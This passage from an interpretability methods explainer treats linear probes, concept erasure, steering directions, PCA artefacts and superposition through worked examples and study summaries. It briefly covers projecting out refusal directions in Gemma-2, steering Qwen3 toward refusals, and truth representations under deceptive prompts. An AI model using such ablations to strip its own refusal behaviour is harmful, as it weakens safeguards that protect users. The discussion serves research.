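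Removing that direction leaves only the perpendicular direction, (4, −1). A new probe with these weights gives the class averages scores of 3 and −3, and the noise in its scores has a standard deviation of √(16 × 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.81. Each average is 3.7 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the new probe is still 99.99% accurate. If we instead remove the mean-difference direction, (1, 1), only (1, −1) is left. Both averages then score 0, and no probe can do better than guessing.

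| Direction removed | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% |
| Optimal readout, (1, 4) | 99.99% |
| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 50% |

The difference can be much larger with more units. Suppose 100 units all have the same gap between class averages, but each has a different amount of independent noise. Let d be the difference between the class means and S the noise covariance. If every round removes the optimal readout, the first k rounds remove S⁻¹d, S⁻²d, …, S⁻ᵏd and their combinations. These do not include d until k reaches 100, when no directions are left. If all the units were equally noisy, S⁻¹d would point along d and one round would be enough. With a finite sample, probes would probably fall to chance before round 100, but the number of rounds would still depend on how uneven the noise is.

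LEACE does more than project out the mean difference. It also chooses the erasure that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared change. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give its general formula, which for two classes simplifies to

new activations = a − d × [w·(a − μ)] / (w·d),

where μ is the overall average and w is the optimal readout. The formula measures the property along w, which avoids noise, and subtracts it along d, the direction in which the class averages differ.

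In the original worked example, where the first unit's noise has a standard deviation of 10, projecting out the mean difference removes 51% of the total variance, most of it unrelated to truth. LEACE also makes the class averages equal, but with an average squared change of 2.08, or 2% of the total variance.

### Information that survives linear erasure

Equal class averages on the data used to fit the erasure don't guarantee equal averages on new data. Even when the averages are equal, a nonlinear probe may still separate the classes. For example, if one class always has an activation of 0 and the other has 1 or −1 equally often, both average 0, but a probe that uses the absolute value can separate them perfectly.

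He and colleagues study another gap, which arises when two properties are correlated. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a chest tube. Of these, 75% have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of the other patients. One unit's activation starts at 0, increases by 1 if the patient has a tube, and decreases by 2 if the patient has a collapsed lung. The average is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for patients with a tube and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for those without. By the theorem, a fitted linear probe gets no information about tubes from this unit. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the activation is −1 for those with a tube and −2 for those without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the activation whether the patient has a tube.

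Even without the diagnosis, a cut-off of −1.5 would classify 62.5% of the patients correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The theorem also doesn't imply that every readout has an AUROC of 0.5.

He and colleagues found the same kind of leak in models of chest X-rays, where chest tubes were still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose a version of LEACE that equalises the class means within each diagnosis group. With two groups there are two mean differences to remove, so a two-class property may need two directions instead of one.

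Erasing a property can also fail to affect a task that depends on it. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) tested amnesic probing on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed only in one noun phrase. The right answer depended on whether the new phrase was broader, narrower or unrelated, and on whether the context reversed the direction of inference, as a negation does.

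In one RoBERTa model, INLP reduced a probe's accuracy on the relation between the two phrases from 80.6% to 40.2%, but the model's accuracy on the task stayed at 79.8%. Erasing the two features jointly made no real difference to task accuracy either. When Rozanova and colleagues erased the correct answer itself, the model's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, though another version's fell by 16.5.

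They argue that INLP removes too few directions to have an effect in such a large space, and that removing the same number of random directions is a poor control because it almost never does anything. Another possible explanation is that RoBERTa's classification head, which has a nonlinear hidden layer, recovered the answer. By the theorem, a linear classifier could not have kept nearly all of its accuracy if the classes really had equal averages. INLP may also have stopped too early because the last probe missed a signal that was still there.

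Rozanova and colleagues recommend "mnestic" probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP would remove. This tests whether those directions are enough for the task, and its results fitted their expectations better than INLP's did. It doesn't show that the model needs those directions, since others might be enough too.

### The refit check

Jiang argues that researchers can't interpret an ablation until they have trained a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe can still predict the property, the ablation did not remove it. In that case, a small effect on the network doesn't show that the property is unimportant, and a large effect shows only that the network is sensitive to the ablated direction.

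Jiang trained five types of four-layer network on three tasks, with four copies of each type per task. The types included transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. The first task, parity, is the odd-or-even task. The second, S3, requires tracking how a series of moves rearranges three objects, which have six possible orders. The third, Dyck, requires counting how deeply brackets are nested, from 0 to 10.

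In 58 of these 60 networks, removing the probe's direction changed a new probe's accuracy by no more than two points. New probes also recovered their accuracy after Jiang removed all K − 1 directions that the original probe used. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees erasure when the class averages are equal, but not merely because the probe's readout directions have been removed.

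On Parity and S3, removing one direction reduced the networks' advantage over guessing by at most 4.9%. A separate comparison in Jiang's appendix gives much larger reductions on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of this effect is uncertain. On Dyck, removing one direction reduced the advantage by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

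Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions from one layer, stopping early if probes fell to chance. In nine of the ten combinations of network and task for Parity and S3, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their advantage over guessing. When random subspaces of the same size were removed instead, they lost at most 3.9%. An analyst who had removed only one direction might have concluded that these networks barely used the information.

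The results for Dyck are harder to interpret. INLP always reached the limit of 100 directions, which is most of a 128-dimensional layer, and removing 100 random directions cost between 31% and 64%. With 32 directions, the comparison is fairer:

| Network | Loss from removing probe directions | Loss from removing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% |
| Mamba | 56% | 3% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% |
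| LSTM | 57% | 28% |
| GRU | 73% | 14% |

The evidence is strong for the transformer and the two Mamba networks, and weaker for the LSTM and GRU, two older recurrent architectures.

Results also varied widely between copies of the same network. On Parity, erasure reduced Mamba's performance by 46% on average, with a standard deviation of 40 points. In one copy, probe accuracy fell to chance after INLP removed 23 directions, but the network still solved the task as well as before. This is puzzling, because Jiang intervened at the last layer, just before the final normalisation and the output head. If the head is linear, either the normalisation made parity readable again or the last probe missed a remaining signal.

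Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after finetuning them on the tasks. On Parity, removing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions reduced Pythia's advantage by 71% and Mamba's by 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. But probes reached chance in only 4 of the 16 runs across Parity and Dyck, so most erasures were partial. Results again varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points for Pythia. On Dyck, removing random directions alone reduced Pythia's advantage by 42%.

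The pretrained Mamba also shows how converting probe weights can produce directions with little variance. Jiang rescaled every unit to the same variance before fitting the probes. Converting the weights back requires dividing each one by its unit's standard deviation, which gives more weight to units that hardly vary. The resulting direction for Parity had no more variance than a random one, and removing it worsened the model's performance by 0.02%. Because the ablation barely changed the activations, the result is weak evidence about whether the model used parity.

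The layer where a probe worked best differed from the layer where removing its direction did the most damage. On Dyck, nesting depth was most readable in the last of Pythia's 12 layers, but removing the direction did the most harm four layers earlier, lowering accuracy by 30 points. In Mamba, removing the direction at the most readable layer lowered accuracy by less than one point, compared with 46 points four layers earlier. One plausible reason is that the model had already used the information before the layer where it was easiest to read.

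The refit check matters for other null results. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Linear probes read properties such as violated Sudoku rules with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions had about the same effect as removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that a readable property need not be part of the mechanism. That is true in general, but this result supports it for their network only if new probes trained after the ablation could not read the property. Otherwise the network could have used the same information from other directions.

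### Whether LEACE would change the counts

LEACE would give much smaller counts than INLP on Jiang's tasks:

| Task | Classes | Average directions removed by INLP | Most directions LEACE would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 66 to 100 | 1 |
| S3 | 6 | 77 to 100 | 5 |
| Dyck | 11 | 100 (the limit) | 10 |

The same is true of Jiang's example explaining the refit check, in which two units hold copies of a label. A probe that reads only the first copy has the direction (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves the second copy intact. But the class averages differ along (1, 1), and removing that one direction erases both copies.

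LEACE would probably support Jiang's main conclusion. On Parity, most of the interventions were at the last layer. If the output head is linear, it has the same limit as a linear probe, so equalising the two class averages should destroy nearly all of the network's performance, unless the final normalisation restores some of the difference. Removing a single direction might then have as large an effect as removing the 66 that INLP did. LEACE would also avoid deleting most of the layer on Dyck, and it would complete the erasure in the pretrained models, at least on the data used to fit it.

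The results at earlier layers are less predictable because later layers are nonlinear and may recover information that no linear probe can read. INLP's count is still useful because it shows that many perpendicular directions each carry some of the information, and a later layer could read any of them, but it doesn't measure how many directions a researcher needs to remove.

Making the class averages equal can also leave the direction that the network uses mostly intact. Suppose a chat model refuses a request when its first unit is active, but the refused prompts in a dataset also tend to be formally worded, which activates a second unit. The class averages differ by (1, 3). Projecting out this direction turns (1, 3) into (0, 0), but it turns (1, 0), the activation for an informally worded prompt that should be refused, into (0.9, −0.3). The first unit keeps 90% of its activation, so the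 model would probably still refuse.

Something similar may happen in real models. In Gemma-2, projecting out the mean-difference direction for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Projecting out a mean difference computed without the direction of greatest within-class variation lowered the rate by 17 points. In Llama-3, projecting out the mean difference reduced sycophancy, but projecting out the logistic regression direction did not. All of these directions detected the behaviour well and changed it when used for steering, so neither test could replace projecting them out.

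### Several steering directions, one mechanism

Counting the directions that work for steering can also give too large a number. Kazei found three directions that made Qwen3-1.7B begin to refuse questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. One came from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder, and one from directly optimising the probability that the answer would start like a refusal. The angles between them ranged from 50 to 81 degrees.

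These directions could all work through a single readout. If the readout is the dot product of the activation with a direction u, adding α times a steering direction v to the activation changes the readout by α(u·v). Any v that isn't perpendicular to u can therefore have the same effect, provided α is large enough and has the right sign.

Kazei's results at different push sizes fit this explanation. When the push was 12% as long as the average activation vector, the answer began like a refusal in 22% of cases for the probe direction, 40% for the autoencoder direction and 54% for the optimised one. When it was 91% as long, the rates were 92%, 100% and 100%.

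Most of these answers did not end up as refusals. They typically began with "As", as in "As of 2024", and then gave a wrong answer. At large enough doses, each direction produced complete refusals in about 30% of cases. Forcing the model to start with "As", without changing its activations, produced them in 37%. The three directions therefore seem to work mainly by changing the first word.

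## When overlapping or mixed-looking plots mislead

Researchers often call features "entangled" when a plot or a probe fails to keep them apart. The word covers at least three different situations, and each needs its own test:

| What "entangled" can mean | Test |
|---|---|
| Two classes overlap in a projection plot | Train a linear probe on the full activations and score it on new inputs |
| Two features have directions that are not perpendicular | Vary one feature while holding the other fixed, then the reverse, and measure the angle between the two changes |
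| Two features share one axis | Compare a linear probe with a nonlinear one, and test the size of the projection as well as its sign |

Any of these can occur without the others. Two classes can overlap in a plot even if all the feature directions are perpendicular to each other, because the plot may leave out the direction along which the classes differ. In the earlier two-unit network, which adds (1, 0) for a cat and (1, 1) for happiness, the directions are only 45 degrees apart, but a plot of the two units shows all four combinations as separate points.

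### True and false statements

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to label statements "True" or "False" and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. For template sentences that place a city in a country, the first two principal components of Llama's activations separated true from false almost completely by layer 14. But in two more varied datasets, CommonClaim (general claims written by GPT-3) and CounterFact (facts such as which language a person spoke), true and false statements overlapped at every layer.

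The plot shows only two directions out of 4,096, so it gives little evidence of what a linear probe could do with the rest. It doesn't support either of Long and colleagues' conclusions, that the overlap is a sign of "limited linear separability" and that it is a classic case of superposition.

Their probe results don't settle the matter either. They trained probes on template statements and their negations, then tested them on 14 other datasets. At layer 16 of Llama, with a neutral prompt, the better kind of probe averaged 85.6% accuracy and logistic regression averaged 74.9%. But 12 of the 14 datasets were template statements joined by "and" or "or", so these averages are compatible with almost any accuracy on CommonClaim and CounterFact.

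The model's own answers are more informative. With the neutral prompt, Llama was right on 76% of CommonClaim and 75% of CounterFact. It answers "True" when that word scores higher than "False", and both scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations at the token Long and colleagues studied. Normalisation divides both scores by the same positive number, so it doesn't change which is higher. The difference between the two sets of weights is therefore a linear readout of the last layer that is right about three times in four. A probe trained on these statements might do better.

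The overlap can occur without superposition. Long and colleagues point out that wording and syntax dominate the largest components when sentences are longer and more varied. The plot would then fail to separate true sentences from false ones, even if the layer had enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

Long and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoder features clearly separated the activations on the same two datasets. However, those features separated different classes: activations recorded when the prompt told the model to be honest, and those recorded when it told the model to be deceptive. They had also picked the features that differed most between those prompts. The result doesn't show that the autoencoder found a difference between true and false statements that PCA had missed.

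Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) make a similar inference in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They plotted activations from layer 31 of Qwen3-4B as it chose between short-term and long-term options. The two choices overlapped heavily at the marker that ends the user's turn and separated cleanly three tokens later. They conclude that the preference was not yet linearly separable at the marker. This may be right, since attention could have brought in the missing information at the later tokens. But the plot would look the same if the preference had already been present at the marker in a smaller component. Only a separate probe at each token could distinguish these two explanations.

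### Negated statements

Sometimes true and false statements overlap because truth affects the activations in two ways. Early work on truth directions found that a probe trained on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Chicago is not in Canada". Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained this in 2024 with a two-dimensional subspace. In their model, the activation vector for a statement is roughly

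a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G carries truth in general. Along t_P, the effect of truth changes sign when the sentence contains a negation.

Suppose μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). The activations are then:

| | True | False |
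|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A mean-difference probe trained on the affirmative statements has weights (2, 4). It gives true negated statements a score of 2 − 8 = −6 and false ones a score of 6, so it misclassifies every negated statement. If t_P were as long as t_G, both scores would be 0. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements would also be perpendicular, as Marks and Tegmark found for some of their datasets.

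PCA on all four groups is also misleading. The first component is the second axis, which has 80% of the variance. True and false statements both sit at 2 and −2 on it, so they overlap completely, although the other axis separates them perfectly. Colouring the points by negation as well as truth would reveal the pattern.

Probes should therefore be trained on both affirmative and negated statements, but that may not be enough. Long and colleagues trained logistic regression and the method of Bürger and colleagues on both kinds of statement. The latter method estimates t_G and t_P separately and uses only t_G to classify. On the 14 other datasets, at layer 26 of Gemma with a neutral prompt, it averaged 86.1% and logistic regression averaged 68.4%. Logistic regression's results also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about six points compared with less than half a point. Logistic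 regression can use any direction that helps on the training templates, and some of those directions probably don't help on other sentences.

### Directions that are not perpendicular

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, two units can store three features at 120 degrees to one another, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If we score each feature by the dot product of the activations with its direction, a feature that is present alone scores 1 and the absent ones score −0.5. If two are present, each scores 0.5 and the absent one scores −1. A cut-off of 0.25 therefore classifies every case correctly except when all three are present, because the activations then cancel to (0, 0), the same as when none are.

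Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues write the score of the readout b_i for feature i as

score = z₁(b_i·a₁) + z₂(b_i·a₂) + … + z_m(b_i·a_m),

where z_j is the value of feature j and a_j is the direction that stores it. For an accurate readout, b_i·a_i must be close to 1 and the other products must be close to 0. The angles between stored directions don't appear in this condition at all. What matters is the angle between the readout for one feature and the stored directions of the others.

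One way to show how many features can fit in a layer of d dimensions is to give each feature a random direction, with every entry either 1/√d or −1/√d, and to score the feature by the dot product of the layer's activations with that direction. If the dot product of every two directions is below ε/k in absolute value, then k active features, each with value 1, together shift a score by less than ε. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features, there is a better than 99% chance that all these dot products are below 0.12 in absolute value. A cut-off of 0.5 then always separates active from inactive features correctly, as long as no more than four are active.

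This guarantee covers the worst possible combination of features. In a typical combination, positive and negative interference mostly cancel. With 100 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of 10/64 ≈ 0.16, so the readout for an absent feature wrongly passes the cut-off about 0.07% of the time. Across 100,000 features, that produces about 70 false alarms, alongside the 100 features that are present. About 40% of the probes' detections would therefore be false, even though each probe would be more than 99.9% accurate.

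Garg and colleagues prove that, however the features are arranged, linear readouts need at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions in the worst case, close to the k² log m that random directions achieve. The proof uses a table whose entry in row i and column j is the response of readout i to feature j. The rank of this table is at most d, however many features there are. A large table of low rank with values near 1 on its diagonal must have some sizeable values elsewhere. When d is too small, some readout must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. In an input with exactly k of these same-sign features, the responses add up to an error that is too large. The same lower bound holds if the readouts only have to detect whether a feature is present, even with an offset and an activation function.

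Feature directions can be far from perpendicular even without superposition. Suppose a layer has 11 dimensions and stores ten features, each present in half of the texts, independently of the others. Each feature adds 1 to its own axis and 3 to a shared axis. The cosine similarity between any two feature directions is 0.9, but a probe can read each feature perfectly from its own axis. The first principal component accounts for 91% of the variance and measures only how many features are present. In a plot of that component, the classes for each feature would overlap heavily.

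Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements are possible on a large scale, with nearly all stored directions pointing almost the same way. They also prove that this requires long vectors. If every stored direction and readout has a length close to 1, each readout must line up with its own feature, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

Conversely, a plot can make features appear to share directions when they don't. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on five parallel hidden processes, three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk, the same kinds that Shai and colleagues used, and looked for the principal components that best displayed each one. Components 3 and 4, chosen for one Bloch Walk process, also clearly separated the symbols of the other Bloch Walk process and of one Mess3 process. The plots chosen for the other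 processes also showed at least two processes at once. Levinson concludes that the network encodes several independent processes along the same directions.

The plots would look much the same if each process had its own perpendicular subspace, as Shai and colleagues found in their networks. PCA can mix perpendicular features of equal variance, as it can mix the classes in neural collapse. For two such features it may return (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so each component depends on both features. Projection can also distort angles. A cube's edges run in three perpendicular directions, but a drawing on flat paper cannot keep all three perpendicular. To find out whether the processes share directions, a researcher would have to vary one process at a time, as Shai and colleagues did. Levinson's method, which clusters sparse autoencoder directions, did recover all five processes separately,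 though with R squared ranging from 0.31 to 0.89.

### Two features on one axis

A network can also store two unrelated features in the same direction, so that no linear readout can recover both. In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about a small network of this kind. A separate language model turns each sentence into 384 numbers, and the network uses them to decide whether the sentence has each of eight properties, such as being a question or mentioning a food, a colour or a country. It gets every property right more than 95% of the time.

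Linear probes on the 64 activations of the network's second layer reach an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For "country", a linear probe reaches 0.49, no better than guessing, while a probe with a hidden layer reaches 0.99. The layer therefore contains the information, but not in a linear form. Unlike the colour of a disc in Othello, "country" also isn't a simple combination of two other properties. None of 63 combinations of other properties, such as "food or person", matched "country" more than 51.2% of the time.

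In a principal component plot, sentences with a country lay closer to the centre than those without one, though no boundary separated the two groups. A classifier that could use squares and products of the first eight components reached an AUROC of 0.97, and nearly all of its success came from one axis. That axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the readout direction for "food". The squared projection onto the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

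The following positions along the axis have the same pattern:

| | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 3 |
| No food | −1 | −3 |

The sign of a sentence's value on this axis encodes "food", and the absolute value encodes "country". Sentences with and without a country both average 0 on the axis, so by the theorem on equal class averages, no linear probe can learn anything about countries from it. The next layer can still detect countries by computing the absolute value.

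Here, mentioning a country lowers the position by 2 if the sentence also mentions food and raises it by 2 otherwise. This differs from superposition in the sense of Garg and colleagues, where each feature always adds the same vector. It also isn't a result of the two properties tending to occur together, since the 1,500 test sentences were split almost evenly among the four groups, with between 365 and 386 in each.

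Ablating the food direction in such a network, by setting the projection onto it to zero, would remove the information about food. But sentences about countries already have a projection of zero, so the network would probably detect a country in every sentence. A researcher who knew only about the food probe might conclude that the network uses information about food to recognise countries.

The puzzle was about a property that linear probes fail to detect, so it shows that such storage is possible but does not show how common it is. Comparing a linear probe with a nonlinear one is an easy way to look for such storage, but only for properties the researcher has already thought to label.

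### Days and months in a circle

Some features need two axes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another.

If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, different days can land in the same place on any single axis through it. For seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62 on the horizontal axis, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90. A plot of that one component would suggest that the model confuses the days in each pair, though a second component separates them all.

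A two-dimensional plot can show two separate features, as it could with latitude and longitude, rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation of its axes splits it either into two statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A circle of days meets neither condition. If a day is at 0.62 on the horizontal axis, it can be at only two positions on the vertical one, so the axes aren't independent, and nearly every day has a nonzero value on both.

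To find features that can't be broken down into one-dimensional ones, "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity and scored each group by how irreducible it was. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked in the top 28. The points in these groups usually formed a circle on the second and third principal components. The first component held the overall strength of the feature, so a plot of only the first two would have missed the circle.

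Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 questions about months, they scored 125 and 143. The researchers fitted a probe that maps the first five principal components onto a circle, moved the activations to the position of a different day, and set everything outside that plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation vector at that token, and it usually worked better than copying all five components from another prompt. When they moved the activations to points that no day occupies, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

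GPT-2's circles are just as clear, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a clear circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

The plane that the autoencoder found also transferred better to an earlier layer than the one fitted by a probe. At layer 8 of Mistral, where both were fitted, the probe's plane affected the answers slightly more. When Engels and colleagues used the same planes two layers earlier, the probe's had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's had about the same effect as before. The probe may have relied on details specific to layer 8.

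### The dispute over exclusive-or

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* is about whether language models make such combinations linearly readable even when the combinations have no apparent use.

The main experiment put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of them negated, and recorded activations from Llama-2-13B at the final full stop. Linear probes then had to predict whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was true, which the model has no obvious reason to compute. If the activations held only a direction for each feature, a linear probe could be right at most 75% of the time, as with the colour of an Othello disc. The probes were nearly perfect. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, they did no better than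 75%, so training must have contributed to the result.

The finding was surprising partly because it seems to predict that probes should fail whenever the inputs change. Suppose a layer has one axis for feature A, with values of 1 and −1, and another for the XOR of A and B, with values of s and −s. In training data where B is always false, the XOR equals A, so a mean-difference probe gives the axes weights in the ratio 1 to s. When B is true, the XOR is the opposite of A. The probe's score is then proportional to

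A × (1 − s²).

If the XOR axis is as strong as the axis for A, s is 1 and the probe performs at chance. If it is half as strong, the score is 0.75 × A and the probe still works, but with a smaller margin for noise. If it is twice as strong, the probe misclassifies every example. The negated statements above are an example of this last case, because the effect of truth along t_P depends on the XOR of truth and negation.

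The evidence fits this account well. In Llama-2-13B, "contains a negation" appeared on the first principal component and "begins with Alice" on the third, but the XOR of the two became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, while one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones. The XOR of truth and negation would also be useful for a model to compute.

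Participants in the discussion disagreed about where the apparently useless XORs come from. One suggestion is that two features sharing attention heads or MLP units interfere, so the model writes each slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. Another is that early layers compute many combinations because later layers might use them. Replications gave weaker results. With the Alice prefix on product reviews in a different model, probes reached over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. In the small model Pythia-70M, probes exceeded 75% on the XOR only at the last layer, at one point in training.

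A small network shows how an unused XOR can arise. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks with 100 yes-or-no inputs, only three of them active at a time, to report for every pair whether both were active. The hidden units learned weights close to one of two values, about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, there are therefore four types of hidden unit, depending on the signs of its two weights. Ignoring the other inputs, their activations are approximately:

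| Active inputs | + + | + − | − + | − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise, which is what the network learned to do. But the four columns are linearly independent, so other weights can produce any other combination of outputs, as Newgas points out. For example, weights of 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3 give the XOR, which the network wasn't trained to compute.

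Reading the first input alone takes weights of 4, 2.7, −4 and −2.7, whose squares sum to about 46, compared with 267 for the XOR. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to rely on the single input rather than the XOR when both fit the training data. This helps explain why XORs can be readable in language models without ruining most probes, but it doesn't show that Llama's XORs arise this way.

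### Plots that look too clean

Smooth curves and loops in a projection plot can come from PCA itself. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that gradients and waves appear in maps of the principal components of genetic variation whenever people who live closer together are genetically more similar, even without any particular migration. Geneticists had mapped these components across continents and interpreted the same patterns as traces of ancient migrations.

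A layer with three units is enough to produce a curve. Suppose four inputs come in a natural order, such as four successive years, and each step switches on one more unit:

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1).

Every step has the same length and is perpendicular to the others. The first two principal components hold 88% of the variance, and on them the points are at

(−0.85, 0.35), (−0.35, −0.35), (0.35, −0.35), (0.85, 0.35).

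The years form a U when plotted on the first two principal components. The first and last years are the two points furthest apart, and the second component only measures how far a year is from the middle of the sequence. Someone who saw only the plot might wrongly think that the first and last years share something that the middle ones lack.

Joseph Antognini and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked out the general case in 2018 for random walks, in which every step goes in a random direction. If a long walk takes place in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the k-th principal component traces a cosine wave with k half-cycles over the course of the walk. Its share of the variance is

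6 / (π²k²),

or 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first two components together draw a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Other pairs draw more elaborate curves, some of which cross themselves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found similar curves when they applied PCA to the weights of neural networks during training.

Three principal components explain 83% of the variance of a random walk, even though it has no low-dimensional structure. When the inputs have a natural order, a large share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence of a simple representation. Closed loops arise in a similar way when the inputs form a cycle, such as the days of the week. If the similarity between points depends only on how far apart they are around the cycle, the components come in pairs of sine and cosine waves. Plotting a pair gives a circle, which appears among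 the top components if the pair explains enough of the variance.

One control is to generate random walks with the same number of points and the same step lengths as the real activations, run PCA on them, and compare the shapes and shares of variance with the real ones. For a cycle, the simulated data should have the same similarities between neighbours but no other structure. Shuffling the labels isn't enough, because it changes only the colours in the plot and leaves the curve in place.

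If the real plot looks like the simulated ones, it shows only that neighbouring inputs have similar activations, which may still be worth knowing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that time horizons from seconds to centuries lie in order along a curve in Qwen3-4B's activations. The order is evidence that the model represents how distant the horizon is, but the bend should be compared with simulated data before being treated as a property of the model. For the days of the week, Engels and colleagues have better evidence than the plot's shape, because moving the activations around the circle changed the model's answers as expected from the circle.
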